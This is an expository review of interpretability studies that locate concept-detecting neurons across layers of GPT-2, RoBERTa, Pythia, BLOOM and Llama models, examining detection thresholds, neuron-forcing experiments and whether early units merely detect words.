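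The stricter threshold in the table is 0.997 for sense concepts and 0.985 for homographs. Suau and colleagues chose these values because they made the share of concepts a model acquires best match its scores on standard language benchmarks, though they had scores for at most five models. They lowered the threshold to 0.95 for the layer plots because the stricter values left too few concepts to show. They did not publish a layer profile at a lenient threshold. At such a threshold, a later study of the Pythia models found most expert units in deep layers.

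Even at a threshold of 0.95, expert units are rare. In RoBERTa Large, the median sense concept has seven among 221,184 neurons, and most concepts have fewer than 50. Seven neurons can lie in at most seven of the model's 96 layers, so nearly all layers have no expert units for a typical concept. A deep layer that has not acquired "football" may still contain many neurons that detect it fairly well.

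The overlaps between different concepts' top 1% of neurons in RoBERTa Large, about 2,200 neurons per concept, give some evidence about these weaker detectors. The closest matches for "chair" as a seat included "table", "bed" and "cup", while those for "chair" as a professorship included "fellow", "director" and "administration". If these neurons had mainly been detecting the word "chair", the two senses should have been each other's closest match, but neither was in the other's top five. This suggests that many of the 2,200 neurons respond to meaning or subject, but it is only weak evidence about the handful that pass 0.95.

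### The comparison with image generators

Suau and colleagues attributed the steeper decline in GPT-2 to the model being generative, and concluded that generative language architectures tend to accumulate concepts in early layers. But all their generative models belong to the GPT-2 family. GPT-2 Large and RoBERTa Large also differ in depth, width and training data, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of architecture.

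They saw a parallel in generative adversarial networks (GANs), which turn a list of random numbers into an image. In *GAN Dissection* (2018), Bau, Zhu and colleagues had examined the units in all 14 convolutional layers of a GAN trained to generate living rooms. For each unit, they compared the part of the image where the unit was most active with the area that a separate model had labelled "sofa", "ceiling" and so on.

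In the first layer, only two units tended to match an object, the ceiling. The variety of object units peaked in layers 4 to 6, and from layer 10 onwards units mostly matched materials, edges and colours. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) also found the most concept units in the middle of a GAN, but at the edge of the network in an image classifier.

So the parallel is loose. Object units in the GAN become rarer towards the output, as expert units do in GPT-2, but they are also nearly absent near the input, where GPT-2 has many. The two networks also have different tasks. A GAN starts from a list of random numbers, and nothing in it looks like a sofa, so the network has to determine what goes in the room before it can fill in the pixels. GPT-2 gets the word "sofa" as input, so an early unit can detect it directly.

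### How much of the feed-forward lead is due to width

In GPT-2 Large, the widening feed-forward map acquired about 3.5 times as many concepts as the widening attention map and more than ten times as many as either projection back to the residual stream. Suau and colleagues concluded that the widening maps are better at learning concepts in single neurons.

Some of this 3.5-fold difference must be due to width, since a map needs only one neuron to pass the test to acquire a concept. The feed-forward map is 4/3 as wide as the other, so if passing neurons are rare and equally likely everywhere, it should acquire about 1.33 times as many concepts. That leaves a factor of about 2.6 (3.5 / 1.33) that width doesn't explain.

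The factor that remains after accounting for width is larger when passing neurons are more common, because extra passing neurons for the same concept add nothing to a layer's total. If a block's feed-forward map acquires 35% of concepts and its attention map 10%, the at-least-one formula implies that a single feed-forward neuron is 3.1 times as likely to pass as an attention neuron. If the maps acquire 70% and 20%, it is 4.0 times as likely. Width therefore explains only a modest part of the 3.5-fold difference between the maps.

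This calculation treats neurons as independent, which they aren't. If attention layers that acquired a concept typically had three passing neurons for it and feed-forward layers had one, the feed-forward maps would contain only about 1.2 times as many passing neurons in total as the attention maps, slightly fewer than their width predicts. The paper doesn't report how many neurons passed in each map, so this can't be ruled out.

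Correcting for width also changes the comparison with the projections. The widening feed-forward map is four times as wide as either projection and acquires more than ten times as many concepts, so it still acquires at least 2.5 times as many per neuron. The widening attention map is three times as wide and acquires roughly three times as many concepts or more (10 divided by 3.5 is 2.9), so its advantage could come entirely from its width. The evidence that widening maps are special is therefore good for the feed-forward layer but weak for attention. The rotation argument also favours the widening feed-forward map over the other three.

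### Forcing the bird units

Suau and colleagues first reported the forcing experiment with GPT-2 Large's "bird" units in their 2020 paper. They fixed the units at their median value on sentences about birds, whereas the 2022 version uses the average. They adapted the method from Bau and colleagues, who had made doors appear on buildings in a GAN's images by switching on its door units.

| Units forced | How the text continued |
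|---|---|
| 0 | A friend who used to teach high school English |
| 40 | Valuable treasures, then a horse |
| 60 | An invasion of house sparrows |
| 80 | Ancestors riding on chicken-like wings |
| 200 | Birds chasing each other, then the word "bird" over and over |

Forcing 40 units was not enough to make the model write about a bird, and forcing 200, or 0.048% of its neurons, made the text break down. One reason may be that the forced values were too high. In the 2022 version of the method, Suau and colleagues took each neuron's highest value in each sentence, averaged these values, and held the neuron at that average for every token. In ordinary text, a neuron might reach that value on only one word.

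Forcing could also select one meaning of a word. Forcing 50 units for the racing sense of "lead" produced text that mentioned starting at the front and a podium, while forcing 100 units for the metal produced text about nickel, zinc and copper. Forcing failed for one sense of "work", whose best neuron has an AP of only 0.85. The text was barely coherent at 40 units, and by 100 it had collapsed into repeating "work". This is consistent with the idea that forcing works only if the model has good detectors for the concept, but a few printed samples aren't enough to confirm it.

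The bird experiment has no control that forces the same number of randomly chosen neurons. The 2022 paper reprints the bird sentences, so it doesn't count as a replication. In the test with "man" and "woman", however, Suau and colleagues also forced ten random sets of 30 units. Forcing the top 30 units gave "he" or "she" a higher probability than forcing the random sets did on average.

These experiments are good evidence that activating expert units can bring a concept into the text. They do not establish that the model relies on the same units when it writes about birds unprompted, and there is reason to doubt it, since setting expert units to zero did not remove a concept.

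The experiments also don't test depth. The team chose units by AP from the whole model, and neither paper reports which blocks they came from. Given the layer profile, many of the top bird units were probably shallow, but that is a guess. A direct test would be to force 80 units from the first third of the model, then 80 equally good ones from the last third, and compare the results. Those results would still need careful interpretation, because forcing a neuron in block 3 changes the input to all 33 blocks after it, and deep neurons may be largely responsible for turning the signal into words.

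## Pythia: weak experts in deep layers, strong ones earlier

Suau and colleagues plotted only neurons with an AP of at least 0.95, and in GPT-2 Large they found concepts mostly in shallow layers. Five years later, Fedzechkina and colleagues also counted weaker detectors in the Pythia models. Most expert units were in deep layers when the threshold was 0.5, but more of them were in earlier layers when it was raised to 0.9.

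The February 2025 version of the paper, *Analyze the Neurons, not the Embeddings*, is mainly about whether concepts that people judge to be similar, such as "cat" and "dog", share expert units in a language model. Its layer results take up only one paragraph and a set of appendix plots. The abstract of the journal version, *ExpertLens* (Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues, 2026), keeps the comparison with human judgements and adds one with sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite a layer's activity as a few active features. It does not mention layers, so the depth results described here are from the February 2025 version.

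### Three models and machine-written sentences

Like GPT-2, the Pythia models generate text from left to right. Their developers trained every size on the same data in the same order and published copies of each model, called checkpoints, from many points in training. Fedzechkina and colleagues used three sizes and seven checkpoints, taken after 1, 512, 1,000, 4,000, 36,000, 72,000 and 143,000 steps (the end of training).

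They scored the outputs of the same four maps in each block that Suau and colleagues had examined, so the formula of 9D neurons per block applies here too:

| Model | Blocks | Embedding size (D) | Neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70m | 6 | 512 | 27,648 |
| Pythia 1b | 16 | 2,048 | 294,912 |
| Pythia 12b | 36 | 5,120 | 1,658,880 |

Pythia 12b has as many blocks as GPT-2 Large, each four times as wide.

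The sentences were generated by Mistral-7b-Instruct, a language model. For each concept, the team prompted it for equal numbers of short stories and facts. Each prompt included the concept's WordNet definition and an instruction to refer to the concept only by its name, without naming particular types of it. The team used 400 of these sentences as positives and took the 1,000 negatives from the sentences generated for other concepts.

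As a result, nearly every positive sentence should contain the concept's name, while few negatives do. A neuron that responds only to the word "poppy" would have a high AP for the concept. The sentences can also repeat wording from the definition. WordNet defines poppies as annual, biennial or perennial herbs with showy flowers, and a sample sentence from Mistral describes them as herbaceous plants that grow "annually, biennially, or perennially". A neuron that responds to gardening vocabulary would gain some AP from such sentences.

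The team chose this set-up after a pilot study on GPT-2 with 50 pairs of words, which compared sentences from Mistral, GPT-4 and an internal Apple model. GPT-4's sentences were the most varied, but they made the expert sets only slightly more stable, and the team thought this gain too small to justify the extra cost. The sets stayed stable when the team redrew the sentences, which is good support for using one draw per concept. However, the pilot measured which units counted as experts and did not report whether their distribution over layers also stayed the same.

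### The layer results

At τ = 0.5, Pythia 12b had more expert units in its feed-forward layers than in its attention layers, which is unsurprising because the feed-forward layers contain five ninths of the neurons. But Fedzechkina and colleagues saw the same trend in the 70m and 1b models after controlling for the number of neurons in each type of layer. They don't make clear whether they also applied this correction to the 12b model, and the plot for that model shows total counts.

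The average number of expert units per concept generally rose with depth in the feed-forward layers. In the attention layers, it was high in both the deep layers and the first layer.

One detail of Pythia's design helps interpret the high count in the first attention layer. Attention and feed-forward layers in the same block run in parallel on the same input, whereas in GPT-2 the feed-forward layer receives the result of attention. In Pythia's first block, the queries, keys, values and widened feed-forward vector are therefore computed from the token's embedding before any information has moved between positions, so an expert unit among them can respond only to single tokens. Only the attention output projection in that block can use context. The appendix plots the two attention projections separately, but the text doesn't discuss which of them produces the high count.

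At τ = 0.9, the team found more expert units in earlier layers, for both feed-forward and attention layers, and they describe this as recovering the pattern that Suau and colleagues had found. The two studies agree only on the general direction. The paper plots the counts without a table and doesn't state how steeply these counts fall with depth. Also, Suau and colleagues plotted the number of concepts each layer had acquired, while the Pythia profiles show the average number of units above 0.9.

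Still, the Pythia result removes most of the apparent conflict between the two studies. Changing the threshold was enough to shift the profile towards earlier layers, even with the same models, sentences and scores. GPT-2 and Pythia may also store concepts at different depths, and Wikipedia and generated sentences may pick out different neurons, but neither difference is needed to explain the disagreement.

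### How one model produces both profiles

In a hypothetical two-layer model, the shallow layer has 40 units with an AP above 0.5 for a single concept, and 12 of these are above 0.9. The deep layer has 400 units above 0.5, and 3 of these are above 0.9.

With a threshold of 0.5, 400 of the 440 expert units (91%) are in the deep layer. With a threshold of 0.9, only 3 of 15 (20%) are. The units and their scores are the same in both cases. The 15 units above 0.9 also count as experts at the 0.5 threshold, but there they are outnumbered by 425 weaker ones. A profile with a low threshold therefore mostly shows where the weak detectors are, and very little about the strong ones can be learned from it.

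In the shallow layer 30% of the units above 0.5 are also above 0.9, compared with 0.75% in the deep layer. Whenever one layer has more units at a low threshold and fewer at a high one, there must be some threshold in between at which the lead changes. If each count falls by a constant proportion for every 0.1 added to the threshold, the example looks like this:

| Threshold | Shallow layer | Deep layer | Share in deep layer |
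|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40 | 400 | 91% |
| 0.6 | 30 | 118 | 80% |
| 0.7 | 22 | 35 | 61% |
| 0.8 | 16 | 10 | 38% |
| 0.9 | 12 | 3 | 20% |

At a threshold of about 0.75, both layers would have 19 units, and someone who used only that threshold would conclude that depth makes no difference. Fedzechkina and colleagues used thresholds of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 when they compared expert sets with human judgements, but they report layer profiles only for 0.5 and 0.9. It is therefore unknown at what threshold Pythia's earlier layers begin to have more experts than its deep layers, and whether that threshold is the same in all three model sizes.

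Averaging over concepts adds a complication. The profiles in the paper are averages, and an average can reverse even if no single concept does. Here are two invented concepts that together give exactly the numbers above:

| | Shallow, above 0.5 | Deep, above 0.5 | Shallow, above 0.9 | Deep, above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept 1 | 30 | 20 | 24 | 6 |
| Concept 2 | 50 | 780 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 40 | 400 | 12 | 3 |

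Concept 1 has more units in the shallow layer at both thresholds. Concept 2 has far more in the deep layer, but none of its units is strong, so it drops out of the strict profile. The threshold therefore changes which concepts dominate the average. Some concepts would then have mostly early detectors and others mostly late ones, rather than a typical concept having many weak detectors late and a few strong ones early. The published averages are compatible with either account, and a profile for each concept at both thresholds would distinguish them.

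### What a threshold of 0.5 selects

A neuron that ranked these 1,400 sentences at random would have an AP of about 0.29 and would practically never reach 0.5. But a neuron can reach about 0.5 if it has a high value on 70% of the positive sentences and 22% of the negatives, and otherwise ranks them at random. To reach 0.9, it would need to be high on roughly 95% of the positives and only 3% of the negatives.

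Some of these errors could be systematic. Suppose a neuron responds equally to sentences about any animal. It ranks all 400 sentences about dogs near the top. If 100 of the 1,000 negatives are about other animals, they are mixed in among the dog sentences, and the neuron's AP for "dog" is about 400/500, or 0.80. It counts as an expert unit for "dog" at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.9. With only 30 negatives about other animals, its AP would rise to about 0.93 and it would pass both thresholds. The topics of the negatives therefore affect how strong a neuron for a broad category appears.

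A neuron with several unrelated meanings can also be a weak detector. If it activates strongly on all 400 dog sentences and on 300 negatives about kitchens and trains, its AP for "dog" is about 400/700, or 0.57. Fedzechkina and colleagues suggest that such neurons are one reason adding negatives made the strict expert sets less stable in their pilot, since more negatives would activate more of these neurons.

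There is good evidence that units for broad categories are common among the weak detectors in Pythia. For each of ten categories with four members, the team found the units that passed 0.5 for all four members, then checked how many also passed for the category itself. In Pythia 12b, 42% of the units shared by "dog", "cat", "horse" and "cheetah" were also expert units for "animal". The figure ranged from 32% for occupations to 76% for sports. When the team paired each category name with the members of a different category, the figures fell to 3–15%.

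The weak units are probably not mostly random neurons, because they also reflect how concepts relate to each other. For 1,000 pairs of words, the team measured the overlap between the two words' expert sets and compared it with people's ratings of how similar the words are. At τ = 0.5, the rank correlation was 0.70 in Pythia 70m, 0.77 in 1b and 0.79 in 12b. The correlation between different people's ratings was 0.84. The match was best at 0.5 and got worse with stricter thresholds, especially in the smaller models, where many pairs of concepts had no strong units in common.

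Part of the match may come from wording that the sentences share, though. Stories about dogs and stories about cats both tend to mention owners and fur, and a neuron that detects such words would be an expert unit for both concepts. The correlation was not statistically significant in any of the three models after only one training step, so shared wording can't produce the match without a trained network, but a trained network could still be detecting mostly wording.

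This suggests an explanation for the layer profiles, although the study didn't test it. The concept's name is available at the input, and a neuron that detects it can have an AP near 1 on this data, which would put many strong units in early layers. Neurons that detect a subject such as pets or gardening must combine words from different positions, so they should be more common in later layers. They would often respond to neighbouring concepts too, so their AP would exceed 0.5 but not 0.9.

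Fedzechkina and colleagues interpret the deep majority differently, saying it agrees with earlier research in which deeper layers process higher-level semantic knowledge. This fits the profile at 0.5, but the best detectors of the same concepts are in earlier layers, so the claim can't apply to expert units in general. Repeating the strict count with negatives that contain the concept's name in another sense could test the word-detector explanation. If the early units are word detectors, most of them should fall below 0.9.

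### When the pattern forms in training

The division of weak expert units between feed-forward and attention layers settled at step 4,000, less than 3% of the way through training. The rise with depth also first became recognisable at that checkpoint. The previous checkpoint was at step 1,000, so the pattern formed between the two.

The overlap between categories and their members developed over the same period. In Pythia 12b, the average overlap across the ten categories was 5% at step 512, 60% at step 4,000 and 58% at the end of training. Some categories changed more after step 4,000. "Animal", for instance, fell from 63% to 42%.

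The individual units took longer to settle. For each concept, the team measured how much the expert set overlapped between one checkpoint and the next. In all three models, the overlap was low before step 36,000 and grew after that, even though the later checkpoints are further apart. Many units therefore entered or left the expert sets between steps 4,000 and 36,000, when the rough distribution over layers was already in place. The team interpreted the low early overlap as a sign that the models had not yet acquired semantic knowledge, but this does not fit well with the category overlaps, which were near their final level by step 4,000. A more cautious reading is that the models already had groups of related detectors and were still changing which neurons belonged to them.

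Sets of units chosen with a stricter AP threshold took more checkpoints to settle, and Fedzechkina and colleagues conclude that better detectors take longer to learn. The result suggests this, but overlap is an indirect measure of learning, because a unit whose AP slips from 0.91 to 0.89 leaves the strict set just as a unit that loses the concept entirely does. Tracking the AP of the final strong units through training would show more directly when they became good detectors. The paper also doesn't say when the layer profile of the strict set formed, so it's unclear whether the concentration of strong units in earlier layers had also appeared by step 4,000.

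*The Birth of Knowledge* (Sawmya, Adler and Shavit, 2025) also studied concepts across checkpoints, layers and model sizes, and it too found clear points in training and in model size at which concepts emerge. It used sparse autoencoder features, which can combine many neurons, so its results don't show when single neurons become expert units.

### What one family of models cannot show

Weak expert units become more common with depth in all three Pythia models, which is more convincing than a result from one model because their sizes span a factor of about 170. The larger models had more expert units per concept, even relative to their total number of neurons, and lost fewer of them as the threshold rose. The 70m model's layer profile at a strict threshold therefore rests on the fewest units and is probably the least reliable of the three.

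The models otherwise share the same basic design and training data, so the study can't determine whether either affects the depth of expert units. Their average accuracy on eight benchmarks was also similar, at 0.27 for the 70m model, 0.28 for 1b and 0.32 for 12b. All three are dense, with the older ungated feed-forward layer, and none reads text in both directions as RoBERTa does. The team suggests OLMo 2, another openly documented family, for future work.

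GPT-2 would be an even more useful comparison. The team extracted its expert units at several thresholds for the pilot, but published only how stable the sets were. A layer profile of GPT-2 at τ = 0.5 would show whether most of its weak detectors also lie in deep layers, even though its concepts seemed to lie in shallow ones. The same profile for RoBERTa would test whether the reversal is limited to models that generate text.

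The study also tested a limited range of concepts. They came from a list of word pairs, each had a single definition, and none were like the homograph concepts of 2020, for which GPT-2's first blocks had few expert units. An early layer with many strong detectors for "poppy" and "dog" might have none for a meaning that depends on the surrounding words.

Fedzechkina and colleagues did not force or switch off any units. They would have had to choose how many units to force, which affects the result, and they had no clear expectation about whether strong and weak units would produce different text. So it is unknown whether Pythia depends more on the few strong detectors in its earlier layers or on the hundreds of weak ones in its deeper layers. The weak ones could matter more because many small contributions to the residual stream can add up to a large one.

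## BLOOM: how the layer pattern forms during training

Riemenschneider and Frank tracked the layer profile from random weights onwards in BLOOM, a family of multilingual models that generate text from left to right. Early in training, the best concept detectors were concentrated in the first layer. Later, many appeared in the middle of the network. The team presented every concept in several languages, so they could also check whether a unit that detects "earthquake" detects the Spanish "terremoto". This helps distinguish units that respond to a word from units that respond to its meaning.

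### Translated concepts and three models

The team sampled 200 noun senses, including "earthquake", "joy" and "eyebrow", from the Wikipedia collection that Suau and colleagues used. A translation model then converted all the English sentences into the other languages.

Most of the results come from BLOOM-560M, which has 24 layers. Riemenschneider and Frank repeated the layer analysis on the larger BLOOM-7B1 with 100 of the concepts and saw the same trends. BLOOM's developers published few checkpoints, and two from each model appeared to be corrupted, so Riemenschneider and Frank also trained a small model of their own on 16 languages. They saved it at every power of two and every 5,000 steps, up to step 131,072. They used it to study how languages align. They did not publish a layer profile for it, though its frequent checkpoints could have shown more precisely when the profile changes.

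They ranked only feed-forward neurons. BLOOM-560M has 24 layers, each with 4,096 of these neurons in its widened vector, for a total of 98,304. The top 500 for each concept and language are therefore about 0.5% of the total. If the 500 were spread evenly, each layer would have about 21.

### The profile from random weights to step 400,000

| Checkpoint | Where the top 500 units lie |
|---|---|
| Random weights | More in the first layer than in any other |
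| Step 1,000 | An even larger share in the first layer |
| Step 100,000 | Many in the first layers, a low point at layer 10, then two peaks, and few in layer 24 |
| Later steps | Almost the same as at step 100,000 |

Even with random weights, some neurons can detect sentences about earthquakes, because each first-layer neuron gives every token an arbitrary value. If we ignore context and assume that 1,000 distinct tokens make up nearly all the text, a given neuron has a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving its highest value to "earthquake", so about four of the layer's 4,096 neurons will do so. Since AP uses the highest value in each sentence, these four neurons rank almost every positive sentence above almost every negative one. In deeper layers, random attention mixes in other words and probably blurs this signal.

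The first layer's share had grown by step 1,000, which suggests that the model learned to detect individual words before it learned much else. Riemenschneider and Frank attribute the low count in layer 24 to that layer's role in producing the next token.

### What a fixed number of units hides

With a fixed number of units per concept, one layer's share can grow only if another's shrinks. In this invented example with 100 units per concept, the shallow layer does not change between two checkpoints, while the middle layer gains 60 units that score higher than all the existing ones:

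| | Shallow, early in training | Middle, early in training | Shallow, late in training | Middle, late in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units with AP above 0.7 | 80 | 20 | 80 | 80 |
| Top 100 units | 80 | 20 | 32 | 68 |

The 60 new units leave 40 places in the top 100 for the old ones, still split four to one. The shallow layer's share falls from 80% to 32%, even though its units are as good as before. Counting every unit above a threshold instead would show a gain in the middle layer and no loss in the shallow one. BLOOM's first layer may likewise have kept all its word detectors after step 1,000 while better units appeared elsewhere.

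BLOOM's 500 units probably include many weaker detectors, because strong units were so rare in RoBERTa Large, but the paper doesn't report the AP of the 500th unit. BLOOM's units are concentrated near the input, with two more peaks in later layers. This pattern could therefore be a mixture of strong early units and weaker later ones, as in Pythia. Checking this would require the AP of the units in each layer.

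One advantage of the fixed number is that every concept contributes 500 units to the average, so a concept with thousands of weak detectors can't dominate the profile, as it could in Pythia.

### Units shared between languages

In the trained model, two languages share on average about 83 of their top 500 units for a concept (about one sixth). Two random sets of 500 would have only two or three in common. The overlap is concentrated in layers 10 to 17. The first layers contain many experts, but languages share few of them.

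A separate test measured how well a classifier could identify a sentence's language from the model's vector at one random token. At step 1,000, the classifier did well in every layer. At step 400,000, its accuracy was 57% in the first layer, rose until layer 5, fell until layer 14 and then recovered. The dip around layer 14 fits the idea that the middle layers represent concepts in a way that depends less on language. But accuracy was also low in the first layer, where languages share few experts, so low accuracy alone does not show that languages share concept units.

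Some of the overlap may come from names and numerals rather than the concepts themselves, because the sentences are translations of each other and these words recur across languages. A unit that responds to "Alaska" could count as a shared earthquake expert in English and Spanish. Comparing the Spanish units for "earthquake" with the English units for "joy" would be a useful control, but the study only compares the same concept across languages.

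Shared tokens are unlikely to be the whole explanation, though. Scores were more similar between languages with the same script, such as Hindi and Marathi, but they were also similar among the four Dravidian languages, such as Tamil and Telugu, even though each of the four has its own script. In the team's small model, scores for Germanic and Romance languages were more similar to each other than either group's were to those for Bantu languages, though all use the Latin alphabet.

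### The keyword explanation

Pythia's strong early units may detect only the word that names the concept, not its meaning. The same could be true of GPT-2 and BLOOM, because all three studies used positive sentences that contain that word.

The untrained network shows that wording alone can put the best units in the first layer, so a concentration near the input is no evidence of learned concepts. The early units in a trained model may still work differently. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports a similar problem with sparse autoencoders. Automatic interpretability scores for their features can be similar in trained and random networks, although the trained features are more abstract, especially in later layers.

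The low overlap between languages in the first layers is also consistent with units that detect specific tokens. "Earthquake" and "terremoto" consist of different tokens, so a unit that detects one should not respond to the other. However, units that responded to meaning only in Spanish sentences would also produce low overlap with English.

The scarcity of homograph experts in the first blocks of GPT-2 Large and RoBERTa Large does too, because detecting a word is not enough to tell its two senses apart. However, homographs were also harder to detect overall.

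More direct evidence comes from Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, who compared feed-forward activity at one word in pairs of sentences. Some pairs used the same word in two senses, such as "bank" for money and for a river, and others used two synonyms. For each layer, they computed

R = (overlap for same word, different sense − overlap for synonyms) / (overlap for same word, same sense − overlap for unrelated words)

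If these four overlaps are 0.6, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.3, R is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. A positive value means that sharing a word produces more overlap than sharing a meaning. In GPT-2 small, R fell from 0.74 to 0.29 over the 12 layers. R was between 0.71 and 0.88 for the token embeddings of the models tested, before any layer had run, so the early feed-forward layers may largely be passing on what is already in the input.

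Ait Hou and Hwa also picked out GPT-2 neurons that respond consistently to one word. About 67% of these neurons hardly distinguished between the word's two senses, and only 0.1% distinguished them strongly. But R stayed above zero in every layer of all nine models, so word detection is not limited to early layers. The keyword explanation therefore also requires that single units detect the word less cleanly further from the input.

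*Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023) confirms the existence of pure token detectors, neurons that respond only to a group of one to five tokens, usually variants of the same word, regardless of the preceding context. A model with 66 billion parameters had 5,351 of them. Larger models had many from the first layer onwards, while in smaller models the number rose with depth before it fell. Word detectors can therefore be concentrated in the early layers without peaking in the first.

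Some early units may do more than detect tokens. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) suggests that early feed-forward layers convert raw tokens into more useful concepts. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) describes a possible example, a neuron in layer 2 that responds to the German "kalter" and the Spanish "fria", both meaning "cold", in the context of cold weather. This is only one neuron, and it might respond to several unrelated tokens that happen to be translations.

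*The Concept Allocation Zone* (2026) tracks where a model's residual stream starts to separate sentences with a concept from sentences without it. The concepts that separated in the first two stored layers mostly had strong lexical cues, as the keyword explanation predicts. But a direct comparison with the token embeddings did not confirm that these cues caused the early separation.

### Concepts without their words

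The clearest test of the keyword explanation, which none of the three studies ran, would be to score the same units on sentences that convey a concept without naming it. For "earthquake", one positive sentence could be "The ground shook for forty seconds and the bridge came down", and the negatives could describe other damage to bridges. If the early units still had an AP near 0.95, the keyword explanation would be wrong. If they fell to near chance while deeper units lost less, that would strongly support it.

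*AIPsy-Affect* (2026) points out that when test sentences contain emotion words, a layer that seems to represent an emotion may represent only the words for it. To separate the two, Keeman (2026), in *Whether, Not Which*, used 96 scenes written to suggest an emotion without any emotion words. One describes a table set for two, with an untouched plate and a small urn. Another 96 scenes covered the same subjects neutrally.

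In six Llama and Gemma models, a linear classifier on the residual stream perfectly separated emotional scenes from neutral ones at a layer between 9% and 38% of the way through the model. It also correctly rejected all 24 neutral stories written to be just as vivid. Identifying which of eight emotions a scene conveyed worked best in later layers, and was 1–7% less accurate than with emotion words.

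This is good evidence that early layers can represent more than a concept's name. It is weaker evidence about single units, because the classifier combines thousands of numbers and "emotional" is a much broader category than "earthquake". The scenes also still contain words that hint at emotion, such as "urn". Keeman checked the scenes against fixed lists of emotion words, but a classifier trained on the words in the scenes would have been a stronger control.

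### Forcing units found in Spanish text

Riemenschneider and Frank also tested whether the units affect what BLOOM-560M writes. They used Spanish sentences to find the top 500 units for each concept, then forced those units to their median values, as in the 2020 experiment with "bird" units. The model wrote 100 texts per concept, prompted only with a single marker token, and a program identified the language of each text.

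| Step | Language of the text |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | Unidentifiable, mostly punctuation |
| 10,000 | Mostly Spanish, with some English, Portuguese and Chinese |
| 100,000 | Mostly English, followed by Chinese and Spanish |
| 300,000 | Mostly Chinese, English and French |
| 400,000 | Mostly English, with much less Spanish |

At step 400,000, forcing the Spanish "earthquake" units produced English text about strong earthquakes in Japan. The team concludes that the model first forms separate representations for each language and later merges them. The generated text stayed on topic in the printed examples, but the study doesn't measure how often this happened.

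The language of the text is harder to interpret. The trained model may mostly write English from this marker even without forcing. If so, the result shows that the units no longer push it towards Spanish, but not that they favour English. Units found in Swahili text didn't produce much Swahili at any checkpoint, so the output language partly reflects which languages the model writes most readily.

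Only about one sixth of the Spanish units are also in the English top 500, yet forcing all 500 Spanish units could produce English text about the concept. The cut-off may understate sharing, since a unit ranked 480th in Spanish and 520th in English counts as unshared. Another possible explanation is that the middle-layer units cause most of the effect, which could be tested by forcing the early and middle units separately.

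In *When Meanings Meet*, Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026) later questioned whether separate representations come first. They studied 26 checkpoints of EuroLLM-1.7B, a model trained mainly on European languages. They averaged the model's internal vectors for a word such as "mill" over translations between several languages, then inserted the average while the model was translating "skirt" from Estonian to French. If the model then writes the French word for "mill", the average must carry a meaning that the model can use when writing French.

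This worked from early in training, and vectors taken from English alone did not start working much earlier. Körner and colleagues therefore conclude that language-specific concept spaces do not strongly precede shared ones. The two results may be compatible. EuroLLM was trained on 4 trillion tokens, so if the checkpoints are evenly spaced, the first comes after about 150 billion tokens, and a short language-specific phase could have ended by then.

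Sharing may not grow smoothly either. *Probing the Emergence of Cross-lingual Alignment during LLM Training* (2024) examined neurons that encode linguistic features in three sizes of BLOOM. The overlap of these neurons between languages tended to increase during training, but it dropped severely at some checkpoints, especially in the smaller models.

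## Language-specific neurons in dense models

Language-specific neurons are the most studied kind of specialised neuron, partly because text in a known language is easy to collect in bulk. A multilingual model has to read and produce French words, but it could do much of the processing in between in a form that several languages share. We would therefore expect language-specific neurons near the input and output, with few in the middle. Two studies from 2024 found this U-shaped profile, but in newer models most of these neurons lie near the output.

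### Two methods from 2024

Kojima and colleagues scored neurons by average precision (AP) for each of six languages. In eight models from the XGLM, BLOOM and Llama 2 families, the 1,000 neurons with the highest AP for a language and the 1,000 with the lowest lay mostly in the first and last few layers. The 1,000 in the middle of the ranking lay mostly in the middle layers.

The team's appendix contains exceptions to this U-shaped pattern, which they describe as the same across languages and models. They fit each profile with a beta distribution, a curve over relative depth from 0 (input) to 1 (output). The curve rises towards the input if its parameter α is below 1, and towards the output if β is below 1, so a U shape requires both. For the top 1,000 neurons, β is below 1 in all 48 combinations of model and language, but α is above 1 in seven, whose profiles have a late peak and no early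 one.

The average relative depth of the neurons in a fitted profile is α / (α + β). For Llama 2 7B:

| Language | α | β | Average relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 1.76 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| English | 0.91 | 0.33 | 0.73 |
| French | 1.37 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| German | 1.06 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Japanese | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Chinese | 0.48 | 0.70 | 0.41 |

Spanish and Chinese each make up about 0.1% of Llama 2's training text, so the amount of text can't explain why the Chinese neurons lie so much earlier. Script may be part of the reason. A single Chinese character narrows the language down, while a piece of a Spanish word may also occur in French or English, so identifying the language takes context. German also has no early peak in any of the three BLOOM models, but Japanese does. BLOOM's developers deliberately included neither language in the training data, and German shares its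 alphabet with languages they did include. But all six languages have an early peak in XGLM, so script can't be the whole explanation.

Tang and colleagues instead used LAPE, their entropy score, with seven languages. In Llama 2 70B, they selected the 1% of feed-forward neurons with the lowest scores, about 23,000 in total. The number of these neurons per layer followed a lopsided U. The second layer had about 7,000, roughly a quarter of the neurons in that layer. Layers 5 to 47 had about 100 each, and the last four layers had more than 1,000 each.

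They also compared the model's internal vectors for translations of the same text. The similarity between languages rose quickly over the first layers, peaked and then fell, roughly the reverse of the neuron counts. They conclude that early layers bring different languages into a shared form and late layers turn it back into the words of one language. Kojima and colleagues interpret their profile in much the same way. The opposite shapes of the two curves fit this account, but they don't show that the selected neurons carry out the conversion.

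### The small early peak in Llama 3.1

Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Language Arithmetics*, applied LAPE to 21 languages in four newer models: Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral-Nemo 12B and two sizes of Aya Expanse. In Llama 3.1, which has 32 layers numbered from 0, language-specific neurons were concentrated in layers 17 to 28, with the highest counts in layers 27 and 28. Layers 0 to 15 had few, apart from small peaks around layers 3–4 and 8–9. The other models had similar distributions. The team contrasts this result with the specialisation in early and late layers that the 2024 studies reported.

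A second test, using the logit lens, supports the importance of the late layers in Llama 3.1. The logit lens applies the model's final output matrix to the residual stream at an earlier layer to show which tokens the model would produce if it stopped there. Tokens in the target language mostly appeared in layers 25 to 30.

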